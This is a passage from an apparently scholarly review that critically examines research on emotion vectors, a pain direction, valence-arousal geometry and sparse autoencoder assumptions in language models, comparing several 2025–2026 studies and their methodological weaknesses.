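A vector computed from Claude's stories about angry people might reflect how Claude writes stories more than it reflects anger. Sofroniew and colleagues first looked at the stories and found that each vector was generally most active in the parts that expressed or implied its emotion. They still thought some confounds from the dataset likely remained.

They then used the vectors to score a large collection of other documents, including web text and conversations with chatbots, and confirmed that the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotion. This is good evidence that the vectors apply beyond the stories. But anyone checking the top passages for "angry" already knows the label, and might have accepted "resentful" or "wronged" just as readily. Checking only the top passages also doesn't show how many angry passages the vector missed.

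The researchers also calculated which output words each vector makes more likely. For the "angry" vector, these include "anger", "rage" and "fury", and for the "desperate" vector, "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is more impressive because the prompt had banned the emotion words from the stories.

Another check used 12 short messages, each written to suggest one emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, someone is breaking into the user's flat and the user's phone is almost dead. Each message generally matched the vector for its intended emotion best. However, the 12 emotions are mostly easy to tell apart, and the messages use predictable vocabulary, such as an angry user wanting to scream. Messages about betrayal or violation activated several vectors in more complicated patterns. It would be most useful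 to know whether the list has the right words for cases like these.

Vocabulary alone could explain part of a result like this. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embedding table, the fixed numbers a model assigns to each token before any layer runs. These vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are at about 0.5, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors from the full models.

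It is also unclear whether the scores for the 12 messages reflect the user's emotion or the emotion of Claude's coming reply. The researchers measured activations just before the reply, and later found that scores at this point predict the reply's emotional tone better than scores at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The "loving" vector was also active in all 12 cases, including one where the user faced a burglar, so it probably reflects the coming reply more than the user's emotion.

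The most convincing check changes the dose in a prompt and keeps the words almost constant. A user writes that they have just taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active. In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, feels great and wants more. The early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger one. A method that only counted emotional words would not have detected this difference, because the user's words are cheerful in both cases.

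The Tylenol test shows that the "afraid" vector responds to danger that the model has to work out from the context, but not that fear is the category the model uses. An appraisal theorist could say that the vector tracks a threat to someone's health, and a vector for "dangerous" or "needs a doctor" would presumably have risen as well. All of these checks compare an emotion vector with its own label, so a researcher who had started with different labels could have run the same checks and found the results equally convincing.

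### A probe that worked only on its own data

The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model also continuously represents how a character feels, even when the character isn't showing it. They generated dialogues with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, then trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt, using the model's activations during that character's turns. They tested the probe on a held-out tenth of the dialogues.

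| What the character did | Accuracy (chance 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the probe over natural documents, where the results were "notably messy". The passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content, and scores were very low overall. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, in which case its earlier results would not show that Claude keeps track of hidden feelings.

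The table contains a hint of this. The probe did better on characters who discussed other people without expressing their own emotion than on characters who expressed it openly. One possible explanation is that the preamble had already described the emotion and the probe picked up traces of that description. The test dialogues would have contained the same traces because they came from the same prompts.

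The failure shows that a direction learned from synthetic text may not work on natural documents, which makes the success of the 171 vectors there more meaningful. It also shows that a high score on held-out data means little when the same process generated all the data.

### A direction for pain

"Pain" is not among the 171 words, though "hurt" and "tormented" are. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for the concept of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It defined pain broadly, to include physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive kinds. Moral pain means being forced to act against one's values, and cognitive pain means sustained confusion or repeated failure. The control sentences were about fear, other negative emotions, things going badly in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events.

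There were 200 sentences in all, each followed by "I feel:". Tagliabue and colleagues recorded the activation at the colon and computed

*v(pain) = average over pain sentences − average over control sentences*

They then removed the principal components that accounted for half the variation among the control sentences. In every model, the resulting direction separated pain from the controls. With naturally worded sentences, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control 93 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The results were almost as good for sentences that weren't used to compute the direction.

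It is harder to say whether the models represent pain as something distinct from fear, because how distinct pain looks depends largely on what one subtracts. With the formula above, the pain direction had an average cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. The controls included sentences about fear and negative emotion, so subtracting them pushed the pain direction away from both, as in the worked example. When Tagliabue and colleagues computed all the directions by subtracting only neutral sentences, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The cosine between fear and negative emotion was 0.66, so by this measure pain was closer to negative emotion than fear was. They seem right to conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, and that something distinctive remains once that component is removed.

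Tagliabue and colleagues had first looked for pain among the labelled features of sparse autoencoders for three models, and found none that tracked it reliably. They suggest that pain may be spread over several features, or that a model may have no distinctive representation of pain and may produce pain-related text from a mixture of other things. A difference of means could not have pointed them to the second possibility, because it always returns a direction.

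The name "pain" may also be misleading. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction to a model's activations, the model wrote about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and hardly ever about its body. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B. At about the original strength, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed", though in five of the nine these words appeared in lists of options the model had made up. None of the experiment's 160 completions, which included tests of other directions and strengths, mentioned physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less to a system without a body. A simpler explanation is that four of their five kinds of pain are not physical.

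Tagliabue and colleagues also describe the direction as responding to harm aimed at the model, not to a user's suffering. Ferrara tested this with 20 insults and threats, each aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. At the layer that Tagliabue and colleagues' method selects, the sentences scored higher in all three models when the target was someone other than the assistant. Ferrara then recomputed the direction at every layer. Harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 15 of 64 layers in the largest model and in 3 of 32 in Llama.

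Directions computed from first-person and third-person pain sentences had cosines of 0.63 to 0.73 with each other, so the direction mostly captures pain in general. It also carries some information about whose pain it is, since first-person sentences scored about twice as far above their controls as third-person sentences did. But a researcher who examined only one layer could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whose harm matters most.

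### What concept vectors miss in mathematics

There is no agreed account of how pain and emotion concepts are related to compare the vectors with. Mathematicians, however, agree on how their concepts are related. For example, every abelian group is a group, but many groups are not abelian. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) used these agreed relations to find out how much of a known structure the vectors preserve.

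Gangloff had a language model write texts about 201 mathematical concepts and computed a vector for each concept in other models, again by subtracting the mean over all concepts. Concepts that were closely related by definition tended to have similar vectors. Word frequencies in the texts reflected these relationships at least as well as the vectors did.

The vectors did not show which of two concepts includes the other. A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but the reverse is usually not true. The first text should therefore score higher on the "group" vector than a text about groups does on the "abelian group" vector, after adjusting for how strongly each vector responds to its own texts. At the layer where Gangloff compared four models, this held for only 54 to 57 per cent of pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. This is partly because the overlap between two vectors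 is the same whichever comes first, so the adjusted scores can differ only if one vector is longer than the other.

The models did represent the missing information. A probe could distinguish objects that belonged to a category from those that belonged only to a broader one, and in the larger of the two models tested it ranked a true statement above a near miss about 98 per cent of the time. Gangloff also recovered much of the information with a different vector. He asked yes-or-no questions about whether an object belonged to a category, recorded the activation at the object's name, and subtracted the average for objects that did not belong. In the larger model this vector scored 0.82 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the usual vector. So the problem lay in the choice of texts, the point at which the activation was recorded, and what was subtracted.

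Gangloff also computed vectors for 48 emotions, and these did better on one test. For each concept, Gangloff found the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name, then checked whether the concept's vector was closer to that direction than to the directions for 11 other names. In the larger model, 78 per cent of emotion vectors passed, compared with 28 per cent of vectors for mathematical concepts with similarly short names. Gangloff suggests that this is because emotion affects the tone of a whole text, including which words are likely to come next, whereas the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word that would be the same whatever the topic. Emotion concepts may therefore be unusually well suited to a method that averages over whole passages, even if they have no special status in the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues say.

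One emotion category can also include another, as anger includes fury. Ekman's theory relies on such inclusion, because it treats many variations of anger as members of a single family. Comparing the vectors for "furious" and "angry" can show that the two are close, but probably not that fury is a form of anger. Gangloff warns that emotion vectors may have gaps like this that nobody can detect, since there is no exact structure to check them against. Researchers could at least try the alternative that worked in mathematics, by asking the model whether a particular character is angry and recording the activation at the character's name.

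## What the axes and clusters of emotion vectors depend on

Sofroniew and colleagues computed 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they are arranged much like Russell's circle. The first principal component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. The second runs from serene and reflective states to playful and angry ones and accounts for about 14 per cent. For the 45 emotion words whose ratings Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, position on the first component correlates with rated valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlates with rated arousal at 0.66.

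The researchers also used k-means to sort the vectors into ten clusters, and got groups that most people would recognise, such as joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility. They call these results "not particularly surprising" and treat the arrangement as a sanity check on the vectors, because they expected that a much simpler program might produce something similar from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone. Other researchers have since repeated the analysis with different words, stories, models and settings, so we can see which parts of the arrangement change.

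### What principal components show

The first principal component is the direction *u*, of length 1, that makes this sum as large as possible, where *m* is the mean of all the vectors:

*[(v₁ − m)·u]² + [(v₂ − m)·u]² + [(v₃ − m)·u]² + …*

The second component does the same among the directions at right angles to the first. The sum has one term for each word on the list, and none of the terms measures what the model does with a direction.

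In the earlier example, the average activations were (4, 0) for joy, (−2, 3) for anger and (−2, −3) for sadness. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 24 along the first number and 18 along the second. The first component therefore separates joy from the two unpleasant emotions, with 57 per cent of the variation, and the second separates anger from sadness. A researcher would probably name them valence and arousal. If the researcher then adds "furious" at the same point as anger and "grieving" at the same point as sadness, the model stays the same but the sums become 28.8 and 36. The main axis now separates anger from sadness, with 56 per cent of the variation.

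A principal component also needn't correspond to anything the model computes. Suppose a model represented threat and loss separately but had no general representation of unpleasantness. If frightening stories usually involved some loss, and sad stories some threat, the first component could still run from pleasant to unpleasant. If two components account for nearly equal shares of the variation, a small change in the data can turn one into a mixture of both.

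About 59 per cent of the variation in Claude's emotion vectors lies outside the two components. The second component has a correlation of 0.66 with people's arousal ratings, so it accounts for only about 44 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

### Changing the word list

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) kept the list of 171 words but used a version of Gemma 2 27B that Google had not trained to act as an assistant. The first two components accounted for 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variation, almost the same as in Claude. The first correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. With only 45 rated words, the valence correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.85 and the arousal correlation from 0.48 to 0.80, so the differences from Claude may be due to chance. None of 5,000 random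 shufflings of the labels did as well on either axis, so chance is very unlikely to explain the correlations themselves.

In the October study of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell recomputed the components using only the 45 rated words. Arousal moved from the second component to the third in all six models, and that component still correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. The second and third components were nearly tied. When Hollowell resampled the 45 words, arousal came second in only 25 to 36 per cent of draws, depending on the model.

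The choice of human ratings also made a difference. With the 161 words covered by a lexicon called NRC-VAD, arousal was the second component in five of the six models. With the 126 words covered by another lexicon, it was second in two of them. Whether a model's second axis is arousal therefore depends partly on the word list. The weaker claim that some prominent direction follows arousal holds up much better.

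This difference probably explains an apparent disagreement between studies. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the 27 GoEmotions labels and found that one component of Llama 3.1 8B followed valence closely (0.89), but no component followed arousal well (0.54 at best). Hollowell then recomputed Gemma's components on random sets of 27 words. In about two-thirds of the sets, the second component no longer corresponded to arousal, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

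Sun and colleagues recovered arousal by fitting a weighted combination of several components to arousal scores for the 27 labels, which raised the correlation to 0.87. But a combination of several components has a good chance of closely fitting just 27 scores. In a harder test, they applied the fitted axes to 44,728 isolated words that people had rated. The valence axis correlated with those ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack. That may be part of the reason, although the people who rated the words had no context either.

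They also report that the 27 emotions form a circle when plotted on the fitted valence and arousal axes. This is weak evidence for Russell's theory. They fitted the axes to valence and arousal scores, so the plot was likely to resemble a plot of those scores. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the fit aligns the axes with the model's ratings of the labels "by construction".

The list also explains why the space seems to lean towards unpleasant emotions. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 words fall on the negative half of the valence axis. Hollowell compared each word's position with the one predicted from its human rating and found no lean in either direction. Based on the ratings alone, 101 of 161 words would fall on the negative half, but only 88 did. Zero on this axis is the average of the list, so a word on the negative half is not necessarily unpleasant.

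### How much is already in the words

As Sofroniew and colleagues suspected, a simple program can find much of the same structure. Hollowell tested this with an embedding baseline, a set of emotion vectors built from Gemma 2 27B's embedding table alone. Word order and context could not affect these vectors.

The first component of the embedding vectors already correlated with valence at 0.48. Hollowell also listed the cosines between every pair of emotions for the embedding vectors and for the vectors from layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The similarity between the two lists was 0.88, where 1 would mean they were identical. "Afraid" and "scared", for example, had a cosine of 0.96 before any layer ran and 0.99 at layer 31. The overall similarity to layer 31 barely changed over the first 22 layers, then averaged about 0.98 over the next five and rose to 0.999 after that.

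Much of the geometry therefore comes from stories about similar emotions using similar words. The layers also contribute, since the valence correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.72, but a plot of the layer 31 vectors doesn't show which part they added.

Arousal seems to depend much more on the layers. Its correlation with the second component was only 0.18 for the embedding vectors, compared with 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that "the network has to build arousal for itself". This may be right, but some of the increase comes from measuring the second component alone. At layer 26, arousal had a correlation of 0.41 with the second component and 0.71 with the second and third combined. At layer 31, the figures were 0.67 and 0.75. Over those five layers, arousal mostly moved from the third component to the second. We would need the combined figure for the embedding vectors to know how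 much arousal the layers add.

In the October study, Hollowell found the same contrast in all six models, with correlations of about 0.5 for valence and 0.13 to 0.18 for arousal after removing the components of neutral dialogues. Without this cleaning, the valence correlation was only 0.03 to 0.07 in the four smaller models. But cleaning lowered the arousal correlation in every model, so it does not simply bring the vectors closer to what psychologists expect.

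Different models' emotion vectors agree largely because the models all processed the same stories, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they share a concept of each emotion. Hollowell fitted a rotation from one model's emotion vectors to another's using four-fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict the vectors of the rest. Across 15 pairs of models, each tested on all 171 emotions, the prediction landed nearest the wrong emotion only once. But in the embedding baseline, rotations between the models' embedding tables made no mistakes. When the two models were given stories on different topics, a method that used only which words the stories contained was right about 88 per cent of the time, as often as the rotations were.

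Hollowell also checked the geometry on documents that Claude had not written. Emotions with similar vectors tended to have scores that rose and fell together from token to token, and the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.907. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because two vectors that point nearly the same way will give similar scores on almost any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two emotions' scores would equal the cosine between their vectors.

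### Changing the stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on the same 171 emotions. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models using both sets. This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the stories.

Correlations for valence were high in all four combinations of model and stories, peaking between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, the stories made a bigger difference than the model. With Gemma's stories, the correlation peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With Apertus's stories, it peaked at 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma. Apertus did better on Gemma's stories than on its own, so the difference can't be due to each model handling its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity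 and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not check this.

Each set had only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the study of Claude, so chance differences between stories should affect each average more than ten times as much. This may partly explain why even the better arousal correlations are weaker than Claude's. It doesn't as easily explain why the same set of stories gave the better correlations in both models.

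The dependence on source is even clearer when the sources include pictures. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for Ekman's six emotions in three models that accept both text and images. They used three sets of stories, two collections of photographed faces, and two sets of synthetic images. The arrangements of the six emotions had a median correlation of 0.95 between different models with the same source, but 0.66 between different sources in the same model.

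One collection of faces, RAF-DB, caused much of the largest change. In all three models, its vectors placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas most other sources placed disgust near anger and fear near surprise. A researcher who had only RAF-DB could have mistaken this effect of the dataset for a fact about how models relate disgust to happiness, even after replicating the result in two more models.

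Xing and colleagues also found that valence was more consistent than arousal across sources. But six emotions are very few for this comparison, because a correlation across six points has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

### Changing the layer and other settings

Researchers also have to choose a layer, and the choice can matter even for valence. In Apertus, van der Ben and colleagues found almost no correlation between the first component and valence in the first half of the network, then a steep rise to more than 0.60. In Gemma-4-E4B, with Apertus's stories, the correlation peaked early, at 0.79 at layer 13 of 42, was near zero by layer 18, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Someone who had followed Sofroniew and colleagues and looked about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-4-E4B would probably have reported that valence failed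 to replicate.

The overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors changed much less than this drop suggests. Every pair of layers scored at least 0.73 on a different measure of similarity. Valence was probably still present but no longer the direction of greatest variation, as happens to arousal when the word list changes.

Even rounding a layer number up or down can change the conclusion. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the point two-thirds of the way through falls between layers 17 and 18, and Hollowell found an arousal correlation of 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Larger models appear to represent arousal better if layer 17 is used for the smallest model, but using layer 18 makes that improvement almost vanish in the models without assistant training.

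Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how much such choices affect agreement between studies. When Jeong used the same procedure and the same written passages for 21 emotions, models from five families arranged the emotions very similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong also compared vectors from two of the models as they wrote their own texts. When two sets of vectors from the same model differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, layer, token position and centring method, their agreement fell to 0.02 or 0.03, which is practically none.

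The high figures are partly due to the shared passages, as the embedding baseline shows. The low ones may reflect limited data as much as sensitivity to settings. One of Jeong's procedures collected 50 texts per emotion from five templates, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. This method produces the same text each time a prompt is repeated, so the 50 texts may have included only five different ones. Still, Jeong is right that a low correlation between two published studies can't show that their models differ. A high correlation is just as hard to interpret when both studies used the same texts.

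### Changing the clusters

Sofroniew and colleagues tried several numbers of clusters and chose to report ten, just as the researchers in the brain study chose 27. K-means also starts from random positions and can produce different groupings each time, so a simple check is to rerun it with a different random seed.

Hollowell did this 50 times for Gemma 2 27B and compared the results with a version of the Rand index that corrects for chance:

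*adjusted index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Pairs of runs averaged 0.69, and the worst pair scored 0.47. About a third of the assignments changed from one run to the next. Gemma's groupings agreed with the published ones for Claude at 0.66 on average, almost as well as they agreed with one another. In the October study, Hollowell found that groupings from the same model agreed at 0.66 to 0.72 across the six Gemma models, while groupings from different models agreed at 0.53 to 0.81. Differences in cluster boundaries are therefore weak evidence of differences between models.

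Some groups were much more consistent than others. The joy, anger and fear groups reappeared reliably and matched Claude's groups of the same names. For a typical word in Gemma's anger group, 95 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours were also in that group. The figure was 58 per cent for affectionate words and 28 per cent for a small group of words about fatigue. The words that moved most between runs included "infatuated", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored".

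Fear, anger and joy, three of Ekman's six emotions, have the firmest groups. This gives his theory little support, because the list has many near-synonyms for each, and near-synonyms would form tight groups under any account of emotion. Disgust, another of Ekman's six, doesn't have a group named after it in Gemma. Contempt shares a group with vigilance in Gemma, while in Claude the words for contempt are in the anger group. Claude also combines fear with astonishment, and guilt with low mood, where Gemma separates them. Another run might move any of these boundaries, so it would be a mistake to treat them as discoveries.

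### Other shapes and other axes

Sun and colleagues found a circle, but Choi and Weber, using the same GoEmotions labels, found a V. Neutral is at the point of the V, and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions form the two arms, so stronger valence in either direction goes with higher arousal. Some psychologists now prefer this shape to Russell's circle. The choice of labels may well have contributed to the V, because GoEmotions has no label for "calm" or "sleepy", the kind of word that fills in the low-arousal side of the circle. Hollowell used 171 words, including both of these, and found only a weak correlation (0.24) between strength of valence and position on the arousal axis.

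A V is a bent line, so Choi and Weber also tested whether the space is curved. They measured the distance between two emotions in a straight line and by stepping through neighbouring emotions. In Gemma-2-9B, the stepped distance was mostly between 1 and 1.8 times the straight one. Allowing for curvature noticeably helped in arranging the emotions along a single line but made little difference with two or more dimensions. They conclude that the space is almost flat and that methods based on straight directions remain adequate.

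Choi and Weber also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, equivalent to about 17 equal ones in Gemma. In the larger study of Gemma 2, Hollowell computed the same statistic from the emotion vectors and got 7 to 8, while another method gave about four. These numbers measure different things, because Choi and Weber's distances are probe accuracies, which averaged above 90 per cent in Gemma. If nearly all pairs of emotions are about equally far apart, the points need almost as many dimensions as there are emotions. The maximum for 20 emotions is 19, so a result of 17 may reflect how well the probes worked more than how the model organises emotion.

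Dominance, the sense of being in control, is another candidate for the second axis. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) used neutral sentences that had versions expressing different emotions, and found the main directions in which the activations varied. The emotion directions closely matched those from eight sets of human-written texts, ranging from Reddit comments to German plays. According to Hollowell, the main directions resembled valence and dominance rather than valence and arousal.

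The words at the ends of Gemma's second component fit that reading well. "Playful", "outraged" and "indignant" are at one end, and "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed" are at the other. If the axis were purely arousal, one would expect "terrified" and "hysterical" to be near "playful" and "outraged", but they stand out on the valence axis instead. Outrage and playfulness both involve arousal, but they also involve some confidence that one can act. Like power in the study by Fontaine and colleagues, dominance could help to separate anger from fear. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings include dominance, so this can be tested directly. Hollowell lists the test as an open problem and suggests looking at the third component, which accounts for 11.6 per cent of the variation.

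### What survives

| Source of the vectors | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 171 words (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Six Gemma 2 models, 171 words (Hollowell) | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus and Gemma 4, Gemma's stories (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.45 and 0.41 |
| Apertus and Gemma 4, Apertus's stories (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.72 and 0.79 | 0.17 and 0.21 |
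| Llama 3.1 8B, 27 labels (Sun and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.54 (best of any component) |
| Embedding tables of six Gemma 2 models (Hollowell) | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.18 |

Van der Ben and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report each correlation from its best layer, so their figures are somewhat inflated. Even so, valence appears in every model in the table, with both stories and Reddit comments, and with both 27 labels and 171 words. Assistant training hardly affects it. Arousal appears in some form in most of these models, but whether it is the second axis depends on the words, the stories and the layer. Groups such as fear and anger have stable cores, but their boundaries are too blurred for a count of the groups to be meaningful.

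The stability of valence is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of one list, but much weaker evidence that models use valence to organise emotion specifically. Hollowell cites studies from the 1950s in which Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to judge the meanings of words in general and found that the leading dimension was evaluation, or how good or bad something is. A list of holidays, illnesses and accidents might therefore give a first component much like valence. Most emotion lists also contain many words for both pleasant and unpleasant states, so the difference between them is likely to dominate.

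### Inherited from text, but perhaps still used

Geometry that comes from text can still be the model's own. Whether a division is the model's own depends on what the model does with it, not on where it came from. Models learn spelling from text too, and a model that spells correctly is clearly using what it learned. The embedding table is also part of the model, and training shaped it as it shaped the other parts.

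The geometric studies mostly can't settle that question. Hollowell says that nothing in the six-model study shows that the Gemma models use the geometry when they generate text. Jeong provides weak evidence that the geometry may not explain much behaviour. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, a Qwen model gave up its correct answer in 80 per cent of cases and a Llama model in 20 per cent, yet their emotion vectors were arranged similarly (a correlation of 0.81). However, giving in to pressure over facts may have little to do with emotion concepts, and the comparison covered only one pair of models.

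Xing and colleagues provide better evidence that models use at least some of the structure. They removed the whole space spanned by the six emotion vectors from a model's activations. This made the model much worse at recognising emotions in faces than removing a random space of the same size did, so the model relies on information in that space. But the experiment removed every difference among the six emotions at once, so the result would have been the same whether the model worked with six categories, valence and arousal, or some other set of directions in the same space.

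In a narrower experiment, researchers could remove only the valence direction and see which mistakes the model makes. If the model uses valence to distinguish emotions, it should start to confuse joy with sadness but still distinguish sadness from fear. If it still distinguishes joy from sadness, the first principal component probably summarizes several other distinctions that the model uses instead.

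## What sparse autoencoders assume when they find features without labels

The emotion vectors and axes described so far all started from a list of words. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its features from unlabelled text, so a feature for anger may reflect a distinction the model itself makes. That depends on what the autoencoder's training rewards and how researchers pick out the emotional features afterwards.

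### What the training rewards

The part of the autoencoder called the encoder sets the strength of each feature for an activation *x*, which gives a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training makes this quantity small:

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty*

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. A popular design called TopK has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token.

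The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from a few directions. It does not measure whether a feature has a meaning people would recognise or whether the model uses it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one consequence with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have one feature for each of three colours and three shapes, so it needs two features to represent a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one.

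The same could happen with emotions. Suppose a model represents anger and harm to a stranger as two perpendicular directions, and a story about a wrongful conviction activates both with a strength of 1. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, using two features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between them would have a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and would also reconstruct the activation perfectly. Training would therefore favour a feature for "anger at injustice", even though the model represents anger and harm separately. Someone who found this feature in a real model could not tell from the feature alone whether the model or the autoencoder had combined them.

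### The shapes each design can find

Autoencoders also differ in how the encoder determines which features are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumptions built into several designs. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a feature turns on for every model activation on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else.

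Suppose a model represented calm, annoyed and furious passages at 0, 1 and 2 along a single direction. A ReLU feature is active on only one side of a boundary, so any feature that activated on the annoyed passages would also activate on either the calm or the furious ones, and none could represent annoyance alone. TopK features have more flexible boundaries because each is active only when it is among the strongest. But TopK works best when concepts point in different directions, and it uses the same number of features for every activation, however complicated the concept.

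Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made clusters of points in two dimensions, only some of which could be separated from the rest by a straight line. They scored each feature by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK features did rather poorly on both.

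Another dataset had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs adjusted how many features they used.

Hindupur and colleagues also built their own sparse autoencoder, SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. In a small language model trained on an artificial English grammar, its best features identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. In a vision model, SpaDE had the best features for all ten image classes tested, and perfect ones for a few, such as French horns.

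These results show that changing the design changes which concepts get their own feature. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the units a model uses, because the researchers supplied the parts of speech and image classes they scored it against. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept too finely. Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another, but a person can be angry and sad at once.

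Continuous concepts cause a different problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's output also changed gradually. An autoencoder can represent a curve with a few features that work together along its whole length, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. They found that, in practice, autoencoders use a fragmented mixture of the two.

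If a model represented valence as a continuous scale, an autoencoder might return separate features for misery, disappointment, contentment and delight. A researcher might take these for categories and count them as evidence against Russell, even though the autoencoder had made the divisions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. In artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes without labels. Researchers who use features to decide between categories and dimensions should probably do the same, because examining features one at a time biases the result towards categories.

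### Changing the size

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a complete list of the model's basic features. Leask and colleagues tested this on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions had added information it lacked, while one that made them worse mostly duplicated its existing features.

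The smaller autoencoders missed some features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. In the larger autoencoders, many features were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training another autoencoder on the feature directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

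The parts aren't necessarily more basic than the whole, because the additional autoencoder is also trained to break down whatever it is given into a few active parts. It accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. But its parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which supports the conclusion that larger autoencoders partly recombine the features that smaller ones find.

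Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. This is sensible for someone who wants a useful detector, but it means we can't use the number of emotion features in an autoencoder to determine how many emotions a model distinguishes. A small autoencoder might have one feature for anger, while a larger one might have separate features for anger at employers, relatives and referees.

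### Changing the random seed

Training starts from random numbers, and changing them can change the features an autoencoder finds, even when everything else stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Those that started from different random numbers shared only 30 per cent of their features.

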